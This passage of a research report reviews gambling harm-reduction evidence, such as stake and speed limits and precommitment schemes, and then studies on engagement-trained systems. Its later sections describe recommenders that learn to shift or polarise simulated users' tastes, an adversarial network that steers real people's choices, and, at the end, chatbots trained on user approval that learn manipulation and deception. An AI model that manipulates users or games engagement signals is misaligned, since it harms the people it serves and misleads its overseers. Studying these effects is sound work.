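Operators largely withdrew the high-stake games, so the results reflect the removal of a product as much as a cap on its stakes. The rise in category B3 equals more than a third of the fall in B2. Online gambling was already growing before the cut, but even if all its growth that year had come from former terminal players, B3 and online gambling together would account for about three quarters of the fall in B2. Total losses on gambling other than lotteries fell by about £480 million.

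An internal government review, summarised in the Department for Culture, Media and Sport's *Online Slots Stake Limit* (2023), found no large-scale move to B3 machines or online gambling. That understates a 39.5% rise in B3 takings, though much of the money clearly didn't move.

Betting shops closed for only the last 11 days of the year, so Covid can't explain the fall in B2 takings. An earlier edition of the *Industry Statistics* (2020) already shows a 46% fall for the 12 months to September 2019, though the new limit applied for only half of that period. The pandemic did prevent a longer study, and the department considered the limit's effect on harm unclear. The totals don't follow individuals, so they can't show whether the heaviest roulette players now lost less or where they went.

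### Testing bets, speed and banknotes separately

Long before the British cut, researchers in Sydney tested three changes to gaming machines that the New South Wales regulator had proposed: a maximum bet of A$1 instead of A$10, slower reels, and no acceptors for large banknotes. Blaszczynski, Sharpe and Walker (2001) reported the research in *The Assessment of the Impact of the Reconfiguration on Electronic Gaming Machines*. An industry group paid for the work, but the main result was inconvenient for the industry.

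In *Structural Changes to Electronic Gaming Machines as Effective Harm Minimization Strategies*, Sharpe, Walker and colleagues observed 779 people during ordinary sessions in clubs and hotels. The machines had different combinations of design changes, which allowed a comparison that national rules do not. People on machines with the A$1 bet limit played for less time, made fewer bets and lost less. They also drank and smoked less while playing.

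*The Impact of Speed of Play in Gambling* reports that slower reels made no significant difference to time, bets or losses. In a related experiment with more than 400 people, slowing a game from three seconds to five did not affect whether they intended to continue. That change cuts the maximum pace from 1,200 games an hour to 720, but it matters less to people who already pause between games, and players who know researchers are watching may slow down anyway.

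The sample had too few problem gamblers to show whether slower reels affected them differently. The researchers also couldn't properly account for players who moved to other machines. Leaving an A$1 machine early doesn't necessarily save a player money if they then move to an A$10 one.

Laboratory studies give more support for limiting speed. Nottingham Trent University's *High speed gambling reduces self control even among non problem gamblers* (2020) describes an experiment in which faster games weakened self-control even in people without a gambling problem. *The Impact of Speed of Play in Gambling* found that results on behaviour varied, but faster games generally led to more bets and longer play and made stopping harder, particularly for problem gamblers.

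Andrew Harris, who worked on the Nottingham experiment, warned that players might compensate for a slower game by betting more or playing more lines. A player slowed from 1,200 spins an hour to 720 who raised the stake from $1 to $1.67 would lose as much as before. A speed limit therefore reduces losses more for players who are already betting the maximum stake.

### Britain's rules for online slots

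In October 2021, Britain required online slot spins to last at least 2.5 seconds. It also banned autoplay, features that let players speed up a spin, and the celebration of losses disguised as wins. Sites had to show players how long they had played and how much they had won or lost. The Gambling Commission's *Assessment of Online Games Design changes* (2023) compared the six months before the rules with the six months after:

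| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions lasting more than an hour | 7.8% | 6.9% |
| Accounts losing more than £1,000 in a month | 1.9% | 1.7% |
| Spins with a stake above £2 | 3.9% | 3.3% |
| Average number of sessions a month | 32.6 million | 39.2 million |
| Total spins over six months | 35.6 billion | 36.5 billion |

The Gambling Commission concluded that play had become less intense. But people started so many more sessions that the number lasting over an hour rose by about 6%, even though these long sessions made up a smaller share of the total. Slot revenue also kept growing.

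In a survey, the share of recent slots players who at least sometimes spent more than they could afford fell from 56% to 48%. Their ability to stop when they had planned to did not change significantly. The Gambling Commission found no large shift to other products. It could conclude little about heavy players because the survey included too few people with gambling problems.

The "before" period was also a poor baseline because many operators had voluntarily adopted similar rules in September 2020, so some players were already using the slower games. An industry body found that the average gap between spins rose from 6.3 seconds to 7.1 after that earlier change. With the same stakes and returns, this would lower the expected loss per hour by 11%. Even before the change, the average gap was more than twice the 2.5-second minimum, which suggests that the minimum affects only the fastest players.

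Because the rules took effect together, nobody can tell how much the ban on celebrating disguised losses contributed. The Gambling Commission acknowledges that some operators also introduced their own stake limits around this time and contacted more customers about their play. The laboratory experiments described earlier suggest the ban should help players count their wins more accurately, but they don't establish that it makes people stop sooner.

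Related rules will apply to new machines in British venues from June 2027, including time and loss limits and a ban on features that speed up play (Tupikova, 2026, *Gambling Commission Sets Limits for New Gaming Machines From June 2027*). Existing machines are exempt, so researchers could compare the two kinds, but players who want fast games can choose the old ones, which could skew the comparison.

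### The 2025 limits on online stakes

Online slots in Britain had no legal maximum stake until 9 April 2025, when a £5 limit took effect. A £2 limit for people aged 18 to 24 followed on 21 May. At the fastest legal pace of 1,440 spins an hour and a 95% return, the maximum expected loss is now £360 an hour, or £144 for the younger group.

Few online slot spins had exceeded these limits. In the year to March 2023, only 0.6% had stakes above £5. The Department for Culture, Media and Sport still predicted that the two limits would reduce slots revenue by 3.3% to 5.9%, because a few large bets bring in a lot of money.

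People whom operators had flagged as being at medium or high risk of harm were 2.4% of players but placed 37.4% of bets over £10. Yet 87% of the bets from high-risk accounts were below £2. A stake limit can therefore stop an at-risk player from losing a large sum in minutes, but it does not affect most of their spins.

The gambling company Flutter tried a £10 limit on bets in 2021. Its customers then placed more bets between £5 and £10, and may have made a few more spins to stake a similar total. Flutter found no sign that they moved to its other products, but estimated that it lost about a quarter of its revenue from bets above £10 because customers went to competitors or unlicensed sites. When a limit applies to every licensed operator, customers cannot avoid it by switching to a licensed competitor.

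The latest data show that total losses on slots have risen since the 2025 limits were introduced. The Gambling Commission's *Market overview* (2026) compares January to March 2026 with the same months a year earlier, before the limits. Slots takings rose by 12% to £773 million, spins by 7%, and the average number of accounts active each month by 6%. The average loss per spin therefore rose by about 5%, and the average loss per active account by about 6%.

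The average loss per session fell from £4.01 to £3.82, and the share of sessions lasting over an hour fell from 5.9% to 4.4%. But some operators had changed how they measure session length, which makes these comparisons unreliable but doesn't affect losses per account.

Over the full year, online casino takings rose by 14.8% to £5.7 billion while online betting fell by 6.6%, as Tupikova (2026) reports in *UK Gambling Yield Hit a Record £17.5bn*. These figures show no sign of slots players moving to betting, but without a comparison group they can't show that the limits failed. Slots takings had grown by an average of about 11% a year between 2016 and 2022, so they might have grown faster in 2026 without the limits. Losses could also have fallen among the few people who used to bet more than £5 a spin, even though total takings rose. The Gambling Commission expects the first findings from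 an independent evaluation by the end of 2026.

### Norway removes its slot machines

Norway went much further than Britain. In 2006 it stopped slot machines from accepting banknotes, and turnover fell by 40%, according to *A Critical Review of the Harm-Minimisation Tools Available for Electronic Gambling*. Turnover includes winnings that players stake again, so their losses may have fallen by a different amount. The Nordic Welfare Centre, an institution of the Nordic governments, reports that the number of people seeking help for gambling problems also fell, especially those whose main problem was slot machines.

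Two differences may explain why Norway's result seems to conflict with the Sydney experiment, where changing the note acceptors had no clear benefit. The Sydney machines refused only large notes, so players could still insert smaller ones. Norway's rule also covered every slot machine, so players who wanted to use notes couldn't switch to another machine.

Norway banned gambling machines on 1 July 2007 and had no legal ones for the next year and a half. A survey of 1,293 adults, carried out in two rounds that year, found that people gambled less and had fewer gambling problems after the ban. The most active machine gamblers also cut back. The survey found no sign of an illegal market or of a move to other games, but it had no comparison country and covered only the first few months of the ban.

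Later interviews showed that about half of former slot machine players had stopped gambling for money or greatly reduced it, while the other half gambled as much as before or more. Online gambling grew after the ban, but it had already been growing for some time, and Science Norway notes that the timing might be a coincidence.

*After the Ban of Slot Machines in Norway* (2013) examined 99 people referred to a clinic for gambling problems between 2006 and 2009. Those referred after the ban were younger and more likely to have a regular job. That may mean a new group was developing gambling problems, perhaps with other games, but it doesn't show that the former slot machine players had switched to them.

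When legal machines returned to Norway, there were about a fifth as many as before. Players had to use a personal card, which enforced a maximum loss and let them set a lower one. So the number of machines, their design and the spending limits all changed at once.

Problem gambling in Norway has fallen further in recent years. Vixio's *Norwegian Problem Gamblers Halved, Report Says* gives an estimate of about 23,000 problem gamblers, down from 55,000 in 2019. Between the two estimates, the state-owned operator lowered its loss limits, and the government made it harder for foreign sites to advertise and take payments. A regulator credited the action against foreign sites for the decline. If he is right, restricting the alternatives may matter as much as limiting losses.

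### Limits that players choose to use

With precommitment, a player sets a limit on money or time before starting, and the system then enforces it. This suits people who make sensible plans but abandon them during play. It does little for those who never set a limit.

In December 2015, the Australian state of Victoria launched YourPlay, a pre-commitment system that every venue with gaming machines had to offer but players could choose whether to use. At the launch, the government cited a study in which one in three players said they would use such a system (Premier of Victoria's *Australian First Pre-Commitment Rolled Out Statewide* (2015)). Six months later, players had activated 23,404 cards, according to the Premier of Victoria (2016). That would be fewer than 5% of players if half a million Victorians played the machines, which is probably an underestimate. The official *Evaluation of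 YourPlay* (2020) made 23 recommendations for strengthening the scheme, and the government accepted all of them in 2020.

New South Wales had trouble testing the idea. In one trial of a digital card and app, the venue and manufacturer recruited 20 players, but only 10 used it, according to Liquor & Gaming NSW's *Small scale evaluation of a digital card app trial*.

In the American screen-time experiment described earlier, by contrast, most participants set limits that restricted their use. But the researchers guided them through the settings, whereas gamblers in Victoria have to get a card and use it every time they play. The low take-up there may therefore reflect inconvenience as well as a lack of interest. Low take-up also makes the effect of the limits hard to judge, because people who go to that trouble are probably more determined to cut down than other players.

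A compulsory limit can also be ineffective if it is high enough. Broda, LaPlante and colleagues (2008), in *Virtual harm reduction efforts for Internet gambling*, studied deposit limits that the betting site bwin imposed on its customers. Over two years, only 160 of 47,000 customers exceeded them. Those 160 bet more often and in larger amounts than the others, so exceeding a limit was a sign of heavy betting. But their betting became slightly riskier after they exceeded the limits.

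### Compulsory limits and their opponents

Finland made precommitment compulsory on all gaming machines in physical venues. *Availability restrictions and mandatory precommitment in land-based gambling* analysed Finnish sales from 2019 to 2022 and found no significant shift from these machines to online ones, or to other fast games such as bingo and scratch cards. The study had no comparison country, and its period included the pandemic, when the machines closed for a time. Sales figures also can't show whether heavy players cut back most. Still, *From Habit-Forming to Habit-Breaking Availability* also found that during the closures people gambled less overall and did not systematically replace the machines with something else.

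Since late 2023, the Crown casino in Melbourne, Australia, has required everyone who uses a gaming machine to set time and loss limits. A player who reaches a limit can't use the machines there for 24 hours or seven days, whichever they chose earlier, according to Lily D'Ambrosio, a Victorian politician. The casino must also enforce a 15-minute break after three hours of continuous gambling. Unlike American teenagers under Meta's two-hour cap, players choose their own limits, so a gambler who expects to lose a lot can set a high one. Someone who reaches a limit can also go to a pub and play the machines there.

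There appears to be no public study of whether Crown's customers now lose less, or whether they play elsewhere. Katherine Copsey, an opposing member of the state's upper house, told the Parliament of Victoria in August 2025 that the regulator had just censured Crown for breaching the limits. Another critic, Ellen Sandell, told the parliament that Victorians had lost a record A$3.14 billion on gaming machines in a year. That total is weak evidence about the effect of the casino's rules, because most of the state's machines are in pubs and clubs, where limits remained optional.

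Victoria planned a trial of compulsory cards at all 43 pubs and clubs with gaming machines in three areas, from September to November 2025. It had also intended to make loss limits compulsory, but then made them optional. The Alliance for Gambling Reform's *Alliance pulls support for Vic pokies trial* (2025) called the trial a waste of time. Such a trial can't show what a compulsory limit would do, though it could show whether people dislike using a card, and perhaps whether they play less when the system identifies them.

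New South Wales dropped its plans for compulsory cards, according to PubTIC's *Mandatory carded play returns*. Tasmania had the most ambitious plan. In 2022 its government promised a card that would limit losses to A$100 a day and A$5,000 a year (AAP's *Shelving of poker machine reforms 'sickening'*). Someone losing the daily maximum would have reached the annual limit after 50 days. Problem gamblers lost an average of A$21,000 a year in the surveys that the Productivity Commission analysed. The card would have cut the losses of someone losing that much by about three-quarters, unless they gambled elsewhere.

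The Tasmanian government shelved the card before it started. A report by the consultancy Deloitte found that compulsory registration and limits would have reduced harm more than the alternatives, though at some cost to pubs and clubs, according to Focus Gaming News' *Tasmania confirms new rules for gaming machines*. In January 2026 the government announced other measures, including longer closing hours and faster self-exclusion (Tasmanian Government, 2026). The treasurer, Eric Abetz, said people "have a right to their own agency".

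The new package also replaces coins with barcoded tickets, which make it quicker to move winnings between machines. The government formally abandoned the card in June 2026, according to Meg Webb's *Rockliff Government Formally Abandons Nation Leading Pokies Mandatory Pre-Commitment Card* (2026), a statement from an opposing member of parliament. Tasmania would have been an unusually good place to test a compulsory limit, because players on an island can't easily drive to machines in another state.

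## Models of when engagement-trained systems would discover compulsive tactics

A regulator can slow a spin or ban a loot box only after noticing it. A system trained to increase engagement might find tactics that nobody has named. It discovers a tactic without design intent when training keeps the tactic because it raises the training signal (the number that training tries to increase, such as minutes watched).

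Suppose engineers train a system only to predict which video each person will watch longest. If people who can't sleep watch far more of one kind of video than they meant to, the system will learn to show it to them at 2am, even if it has no concept of insomnia or regret.

### Picking, timing and inventing

A system could encourage compulsive use by picking items that exploit an existing weakness, by arranging rewards over time, or by inventing a new feature, such as a streak. These make very different demands:

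| | Picking items | Arranging rewards over time | Inventing a feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available actions | Choose among existing items | Control the order of items or the timing of alerts | Change the app, or propose changes to people who can |
| Planning horizon | The next item | A whole session or longer | Days to months |
| Feedback | Clicks or watch time for each item | Use that follows a whole sequence | Use of the app with and without the feature |
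| Exploration | Little, because past records already contain the pattern | Trying many sequences | Trying things that no past record covers |

Picking which items to show is the easiest, and an ordinary ranking model can do it. To arrange rewards over time, a system must sometimes show a duller item now to increase use later, and it must credit that later use to the earlier choice. It also has far more options to try, since even ten posts can appear in 3,628,800 orders.

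A ranking model will never invent a streak feature, however long it trains, because it can't add features to the app. An AI agent that could rewrite the app and test the result on users might invent one. A company that tests its employees' ideas might too.

### A/B tests as a learning algorithm

Repeated A/B tests, in which a company tries each change on a random group of users, work much like a learning algorithm. Staff propose changes, and the company scores them by how users behave and keeps the best. If it keeps 50 changes that each lengthen sessions by 1%, sessions end up 64% longer.

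A change can be selected without anyone knowing why it worked. A designer might remove the clock from the screen to make it look tidier, and the change might be selected because people lose track of time, which the designer didn't intend.

Which changes a platform keeps depends partly on how long it tests them. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) draws on a workshop with experts from seven large platforms. It reports that tests used to decide whether to launch a feature typically run for one to two weeks, though teams also compare users over 6 to 12 months with a group that didn't get the new features. A change that raises use for two weeks but drives people away after three months would pass the shorter test.

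### A user with inconsistent preferences

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model a user with an impulsive side and a reflective side. After each item, the impulsive side goes straight on to the next with probability p; otherwise, the reflective side decides whether to leave. They call p "moreishness", a word for the quality that makes foods like potato chips hard to stop eating.

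The reflective side stays interested after each item with probability q. While it is interested, items have an average value of v. After that they are worth nothing to it. Every item also costs W, the value of what the user could have been doing instead. This gives:

**expected items per session = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)**

**expected net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)**

In each formula, the first part covers the items the user wanted and the second covers the extra ones. The user's reflective side foresees both and doesn't open the app if the net benefit would be negative.

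Take v = 1, W = 0.6 and q = 0.8, so that the user wants five items on average:

| Moreishness (p) | Items per session | Net benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 1.4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 0.2 |
| 0.8 | None, because the user stays away | 0 |

If a company can change only moreishness, engagement peaks where the user's net benefit reaches zero, here at about p = 0.77, with 8.3 items per session. If the company kept raising p, engagement would climb and then collapse as the user went "cold turkey".

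The company in this model wants to make users happy, and it treats longer sessions as a sign that they are. That would be right if sessions grew because the content got better, but the company can't tell from session length alone whether that is why they grew.

Kleinberg and colleagues also prove more generally that when the most engaging content differs from the content that is best for users, the engaging content is either more moreish or holds users' interest for longer while giving less value per item. An example of the second kind is a long series of instructional videos when one short video would have been enough. If nothing on offer is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, maximising engagement serves users nearly as well as possible.

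Engagement can rise for good reasons. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) models one at Netflix, where better recommendations increase viewing by steering people from the popular default to titles they like more.

### Two feeds

Now compare the feed in the table's first row, Feed A, with an invented Feed B. On Feed B only one item in five is any good, but it holds people for 20 items:

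| | Feed A | Feed B |
|---|---|---|
| Average value per item | 1 | 0.4 (a value of 2 on one item in five) |
| Cost of the user's time per item | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Items per session | 5 | 20 |
| Net benefit per session | +2 | −4 |

A system rewarded for session length selects Feed B. But the user in Kleinberg's model would foresee the loss and never open it. Feed B gets more session time only if people misjudge how the session will go or are unable to stay away.

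How long people must keep returning for Feed B to serve more items than Feed A depends on the period over which the system counts. Suppose people open Feed A once a day indefinitely, and open Feed B once a day until they quit for good. Over a week, Feed A serves 35 items per person, and Feed B passes that total on the second day. Over a year, Feed A serves 1,825 items, and Feed B passes that total only if people stay for 92 days. A system trained on weekly totals would choose Feed B even if everybody left after two days.

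### Spacing out the rewards

Even a user with perfect self-control can end up with a feed of mostly dull items. In *Engagement Maximization*, Hébert and Zhong (2022) work out how a platform should release information to a user who can leave at any time.

In their example, a user has two options and doesn't know which is right. A correct choice earns 1, a wrong one loses 1, and each unit of time spent waiting loses 2. The user can absorb only so much information at once, so more reliable signals arrive less often. The user would do best with a signal that is right 73% of the time, for an expected gain of 0.24. If the platform sends one that is right 92% of the time, the average wait is about 3.6 times as long and the expected gain falls to 0.02. The user still waits, because guessing immediately would gain nothing on average.

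The platform gets the most attention by reducing the user's gain to nothing. For a feed, this means showing mostly irrelevant items, with a few very informative ones at random times. This is very close to a random-ratio schedule, so a user who had a reason to start always has a reason to continue.

This user breaks even and has no wish to cut down, so the behaviour isn't compulsive. The platform knows the user's preferences perfectly and can send any signal. When Hébert and Zhong restrict the available signals, the user can keep some of the benefit. Their proof identifies the best schedule for the platform but doesn't show that a learning system with a limited stock of videos would find it.

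*Getting the Agent to Wait* (2024) studies an expert who wants only to prolong a consultation with a user. When the two start with different beliefs, the expert often does best to deal first with the possibility the user already favours.

In other models, past use changes the user. In *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory* (2026), watch time builds up a stock of "addiction capital". At first a larger stock makes people more engaged, but above a threshold they become tired and further watching may make them worse off. A system that could plan ahead would have an incentive to build up the stock, unlike one that chose one video at a time.

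### What simulated recommenders learned

Three groups of researchers trained systems on simulated users to see whether the systems would learn to change the users. The results depend heavily on the researchers' assumptions about how people respond.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, call an incentive hidden if a learner behaves as though it weren't there. In one test, a learner could give up half a point now to gain a full point in the next round. The researchers rewarded it only for the current round, so it should have refused, and ordinary learners almost always did. But when the researchers trained many learners side by side and regularly replaced the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, the learners often made the sacrifice, especially in large groups.

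The replacement step resembles repeated A/B testing. Each version of a feed may optimise only for the next click, but selection among versions favours those that increase engagement later.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site. They assumed that showing people a type of article always made them more interested in it, and that people used the site more often when the top article interested them more. They scored the system on how accurately it predicted clicks. With the replacement step, accuracy improved faster, and users' interests changed faster and further. Users' interests also changed without that step, because the researchers had assumed that exposure increased interest.

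In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues assumed that people drift towards "convenient" tastes, meaning those they expect the feed to satisfy. In their model, people with certain tastes were also more predictable, so a system could earn more by moving users towards those tastes.

| System | Total engagement | Value of the same choices by users' original tastes |
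|---|---|---|
| Considers only the next step | 5.71 | 1.99 |
| Plans ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 |
| Plans ahead, with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 |

Planning ahead raised engagement by 31%, but users were no better off when judged by their original tastes. The penalty fixed this but reduced the planner's engagement by 30%, a loss a company might not accept voluntarily. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setting in which manipulation would be rewarded.

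Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, had a system recommend each user 30 articles from left-wing, centrist and right-wing sources. They assumed that articles from the opposing side make people more likely to click on articles from their own. The system learned to use roughly the first quarter of its recommendations to find out which side a user was on. It then showed mostly opposing articles, which got few clicks, and switched to the user's own side for the second half. It did this to left-wing and right-wing users but not to the centrist, whom it had no way to polarise.

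A crude alternative earned a similar reward by recommending sources at random for ten rounds and then sticking with whichever had done best. The manipulation therefore added little reward, yet training repeatedly produced it.

None of these experiments simulated users who regret their use or try to stop. They model changes in tastes and opinions, so they bear on compulsion only indirectly. They do show that a standard learning algorithm can learn to exploit a weakness that researchers have built into a simulated user, even when doing so lowers engagement at first, but they don't show whether real people have that weakness.

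### Short horizons and noisy signals

Many recommenders optimize only a step or so ahead, which should keep them from learning to withhold rewards for later gain. They can still learn to pick compulsive items, because those increase engagement immediately. A short horizon also doesn't fully prevent delayed effects. Carroll's short-sighted system also shifted users' tastes, though less, and one short-sighted algorithm in Krueger's tests kept sacrificing immediate reward for later reward in three of five runs, even without the replacement step.

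A short horizon also leaves quitting out of the score, so the weekly total favours Feed B. A longer horizon would count the people who quit, but it would also let the system raise its score by arranging rewards over time. It is hard to say in general which horizon is safer.

Long-term effects are difficult to measure. To reliably detect a rise in monthly retention from 80% to 80.1%, a company needs about 2.5 million users in each group. For a 1% rise in session length, about 160,000 per group are enough if the standard deviation of session length equals its average. *Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable* (2026) reports, for example, that fewer users left a job-matching site when it changed its rankings to retain them, but the result was statistically inconclusive.

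Companies often use short-term measures that seem to predict retention in place of retention itself. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes one such measure at Pinterest that improved the overall figures while retention among less committed users tended to fall. Noise makes it harder for a system to discover tactics that work slowly, such as streaks, and harder to notice that a tactic is slowly driving people away.

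### Does retention penalise regret?

People who regret their sessions may stop coming back, so a system trained on retention should avoid causing regret. Cunningham and colleagues describe a Facebook test that gives some support for this. A random group got a feed with weaker filters against clickbait and other low-quality posts, and their activity was higher after a month but lower after two years.

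Some models' assumptions rule out users who stay and regret it. In *Modeling Churn in Recommender Systems with Aggregated Preferences* (2025), users leave as soon as they see something they dislike, and their welfare is measured by the number of items they like.

Leaving is often harder than that. Suppose that quitting the app would leave a user worse off by 6 a day because friends arrange everything on it. Feed B leaves the user worse off by only 4 a day, so staying is better than quitting. Feed A and Feed B then have the same retention, and if the system also gives any weight to session length, it picks Feed B. The students who stayed on Instagram for fear of missing out were in a similar position.

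A retention target fails more directly when use is compulsive. Someone who deletes an app on Sunday and reinstalls it on Monday counts as a returning user. Regret lowers retention only when people act on it by staying away, and use is compulsive partly because they find that hard.

*Addictive Platforms* finds that when attention is scarce, more competition can lead companies to make their services worse but more addictive, because each wants to take users' time from the others. In *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (2024), an app that switches to very addictive content gets longer but fewer sessions. The switch can still push a better rival to show fewer adverts, which benefits the rival's users somewhat.

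### Asking people

A system trained to maximize user satisfaction could detect regret in people who keep using it. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, assume that people give more weight to lasting value when they rate an item than when they choose it. A system can then combine ratings and choices to estimate how valuable and how tempting each item is.

Recommending only the worthiest items wouldn't work, because people may not watch them. One of the researchers once rented *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD and returned it unwatched four months later. Their system is therefore designed to maximise the value of what people do, including outside the app. For a student who should be revising for an exam, it might avoid tempting recommendations or make none at all. A company that depends on advertising revenue has little reason to adopt that goal.

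Platforms also survey few users, so they train models to predict everyone else's answers. One platform told Cunningham's workshop that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with real answers, so they accounted for about 4% of the variation. Krueger and colleagues also point out that a system trained on human feedback can improve its score by changing what people like.

Surveys may be more useful for checking a feed than for training it. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest comparing people's satisfaction after sessions of different lengths. If satisfaction rises with session length and then falls, the content is probably valuable but too hard to stop consuming. Break reminders can also help check a feed. Users who are still interested will carry on after a reminder, so if many people leave as soon as one appears, they had probably stayed longer than they wanted to.

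## Experiments and deployed systems trained to hold people's attention

The simulated users in those experiments had only the weaknesses researchers gave them. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, trained software to find weaknesses in how real people make choices.

### Learning when to pay

In the main experiment, participants chose between two squares 100 times. Before each choice, software decided whether each square would pay. After choosing, participants saw either a smiley face, worth one cent, or a sad face. The software was designed to get people to choose one square, the target, as often as possible, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square.

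Trying out huge numbers of schedules on people wasn't practical, so Dezfouli and colleagues worked in three steps:

1. They trained a neural network to imitate 484 people who had done the task with other schedules.
2. They trained a second network, the "adversary", to steer the imitation. The adversary earned a point whenever the imitation chose the target.
3. They tested the adversary on 157 new people.

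The new participants chose the target 70% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the schedule had no effect.

Simulations suggest how the adversary did it. In one, it rewarded every choice of the target square at first and then only some of them, which saved rewards for later. When the simulated person tried the other square, the adversary briefly rewarded the target more often. It assigned the other square's rewards when the simulated person was unlikely to choose it, so most went unnoticed.

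The rules made intermittent reward unavoidable, although nobody programmed the adversary to use it. Someone who chose the target 70 times could win on at most 25 of those choices, or 36%. The adversary learned when to give rewards only from choices and rewards, so it can't have copied the timing from human writing.

Unlike a slot machine, the adversary also changed the odds according to what the person had just done. Because everyone made 100 choices, the experiment can't show whether such a schedule would keep people playing longer.

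Dezfouli and colleagues also tested a ten-round trust game. In each round, a participant could send the adversary up to 20 units of money. The researchers tripled the amount, and the adversary chose how much to return. An adversary trained to earn as much as possible repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. A gambler who wins early and then loses has a similar experience, though a slot machine produces it by chance. Another adversary, trained to equalise the two players' earnings, also sometimes repaid a lot early on to build trust, but it left a smaller gap between the players' earnings.

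### A competition to steer choices

The two-square task came from a competition that Dan and Loewenstein announced in *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (2019). Contestants could submit either a fixed schedule or a program that adapted to each person. In the organisers' simulations, a fixed schedule designed for the exact learner being simulated led it to choose the target 64% of the time, and an adaptive one 70%. Schedules designed for a different kind of learner reached only 53% and 52%.

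The organisers tested the entries on 3,521 people. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes the most successful program, which led people to choose the target 69.8% of the time. Its designers wrote its rules by hand. According to the team's account, *Behind RaCaS*, colleagues who tried out early schedules kept saying they had worked out the logic, so the designers gave people a pattern to find. The target rewarded every second click at first, then every third, then every fourth, then every fifth. If someone tried the other square, the pattern stopped until they came back.

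This is closer to a fixed-ratio schedule than to a slot machine's, yet it steered people about as well as the schedule that Dezfouli's adversary learned. The two experiments used different participants, so the comparison is rough, but it doesn't support the idea that unpredictable rewards steer people best. The pattern also cost people money. They won about 25 rewards on average, no more than if they had chosen at random, while those who divided their choices fairly evenly won 28.

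It is less clear whether mathematical models beat intuition at designing fixed schedules. Technion UK's *Beyond intuition* (2025) reports that the most effective schedule came from a model of human choice called CATIE and significantly outperformed schedules based on intuition. But the team behind the hand-written program says that its own intuition-based fixed schedule reached about 64% and did not differ significantly from the winning schedule.

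### Notifications that learn

Companies have trained systems to choose notifications for millions of people. According to Duolingo's *Hi, it's Duo: the AI behind the meme*, the company used to pick its practice reminders at random from a pool of messages it had already tested on a small number of learners. It then built a bandit algorithm, which tries different messages from the pool and gradually favours those that work best. The algorithm counted a reminder as a success if the learner did a lesson within two hours.

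Kevin Yancey and Burr Settles reported in 2020 that the algorithm they developed to choose Duolingo's reminders raised the number of daily users by 0.5% and the retention of new users by 2%. Duolingo also released data on 200 million reminders sent over 35 days, which lets outsiders study which messages worked.

Duolingo's algorithm learned which reminders to send, but people at the company wrote them. If a reminder that makes people feel guilty works well, the algorithm will send it more often. Because reminders lose their novelty, engineers also built in a penalty for repeating a recent one, rather than leaving the algorithm to learn that variety helps. Learners may find the changing messages unpredictable.

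Facebook's system had a simpler choice, to send a notification or drop it. Gauci, Conti and colleagues (2018), in *Horizon*, explain that the company's earlier models predicted whether people would click, which missed effects that appeared long after the notification. The new system used reinforcement learning, in which software learns from the rewards that follow its actions. It earned rewards for activity and interactions on Facebook and paid a penalty for each notification it sent. It then compared two estimates:

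**gain from sending = expected future reward if sent − expected future reward if dropped**

Suppose sending a notification raises the expected reward from 9.9 to 10 for one person and from 1 to 3 for another. The second person is the better target, although the first uses Facebook more. Casinos use the same logic when they try not to spend bonuses on people who would have come anyway.

The system retrained daily on the results of its own decisions, some of which it made partly at random to test alternatives. In a live test, it was at first no better than the old system but soon outperformed it. Gauci and colleagues report a "significant improvement" in activity and meaningful interactions but don't say how large it was.

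When a system drops some notifications, the rest arrive intermittently. A system that optimizes over a long enough period might learn that sending fewer alerts brings people back more often. Facebook's system had little opportunity to learn this, because a separate controller kept the share of notifications it sent close to the old system's. It could learn whom to notify and when, but not how many notifications to send overall.

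Twitter tried using reinforcement learning to decide when to send notifications. In *Is now a good time?*, O'Brien, Wu and colleagues report that this improved retention in a live experiment. They were concerned that too many notifications would lead people to switch them off, so a system trained this way may sometimes do best by sending nothing.

None of these results shows whether people were glad they came back. Outsiders also have little recent information about these systems. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still calls Horizon the clearest public account of the infrastructure behind them, more than seven years after Facebook described it.

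### Do people want what a ranker shows them?

Smitha Milli and colleagues surveyed Twitter users for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). They compared tweets from Twitter's ranked timeline, which selected and ordered tweets to increase engagement, with the tweets each person would have seen in chronological order.

Users said they wanted to see tweets like those in the ranked timeline slightly more than tweets like those in the chronological one, by 0.06 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, a user would prefer a ranked tweet to a chronological one about 52% of the time. But users rated ranked political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than chronological ones. Ranked tweets were also angrier, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostile towards political opponents.

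Twitter's engineers chose engagement as the ranker's goal, and the ranker probably learned from past behaviour that angry tweets get reactions. But the audit compared two finished timelines, which can differ in other ways, such as how many tweets come from accounts the user doesn't follow. The results are evidence of a gap between engagement and what people want to see. They aren't evidence of compulsive use, because the audit didn't measure how long people stayed.

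### Chatbots trained on approval

Unlike a ranker, which can only choose among existing posts, a chatbot can write whatever earns it a reward. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In each round, the chatbot talked to many simulated users, and training then made highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

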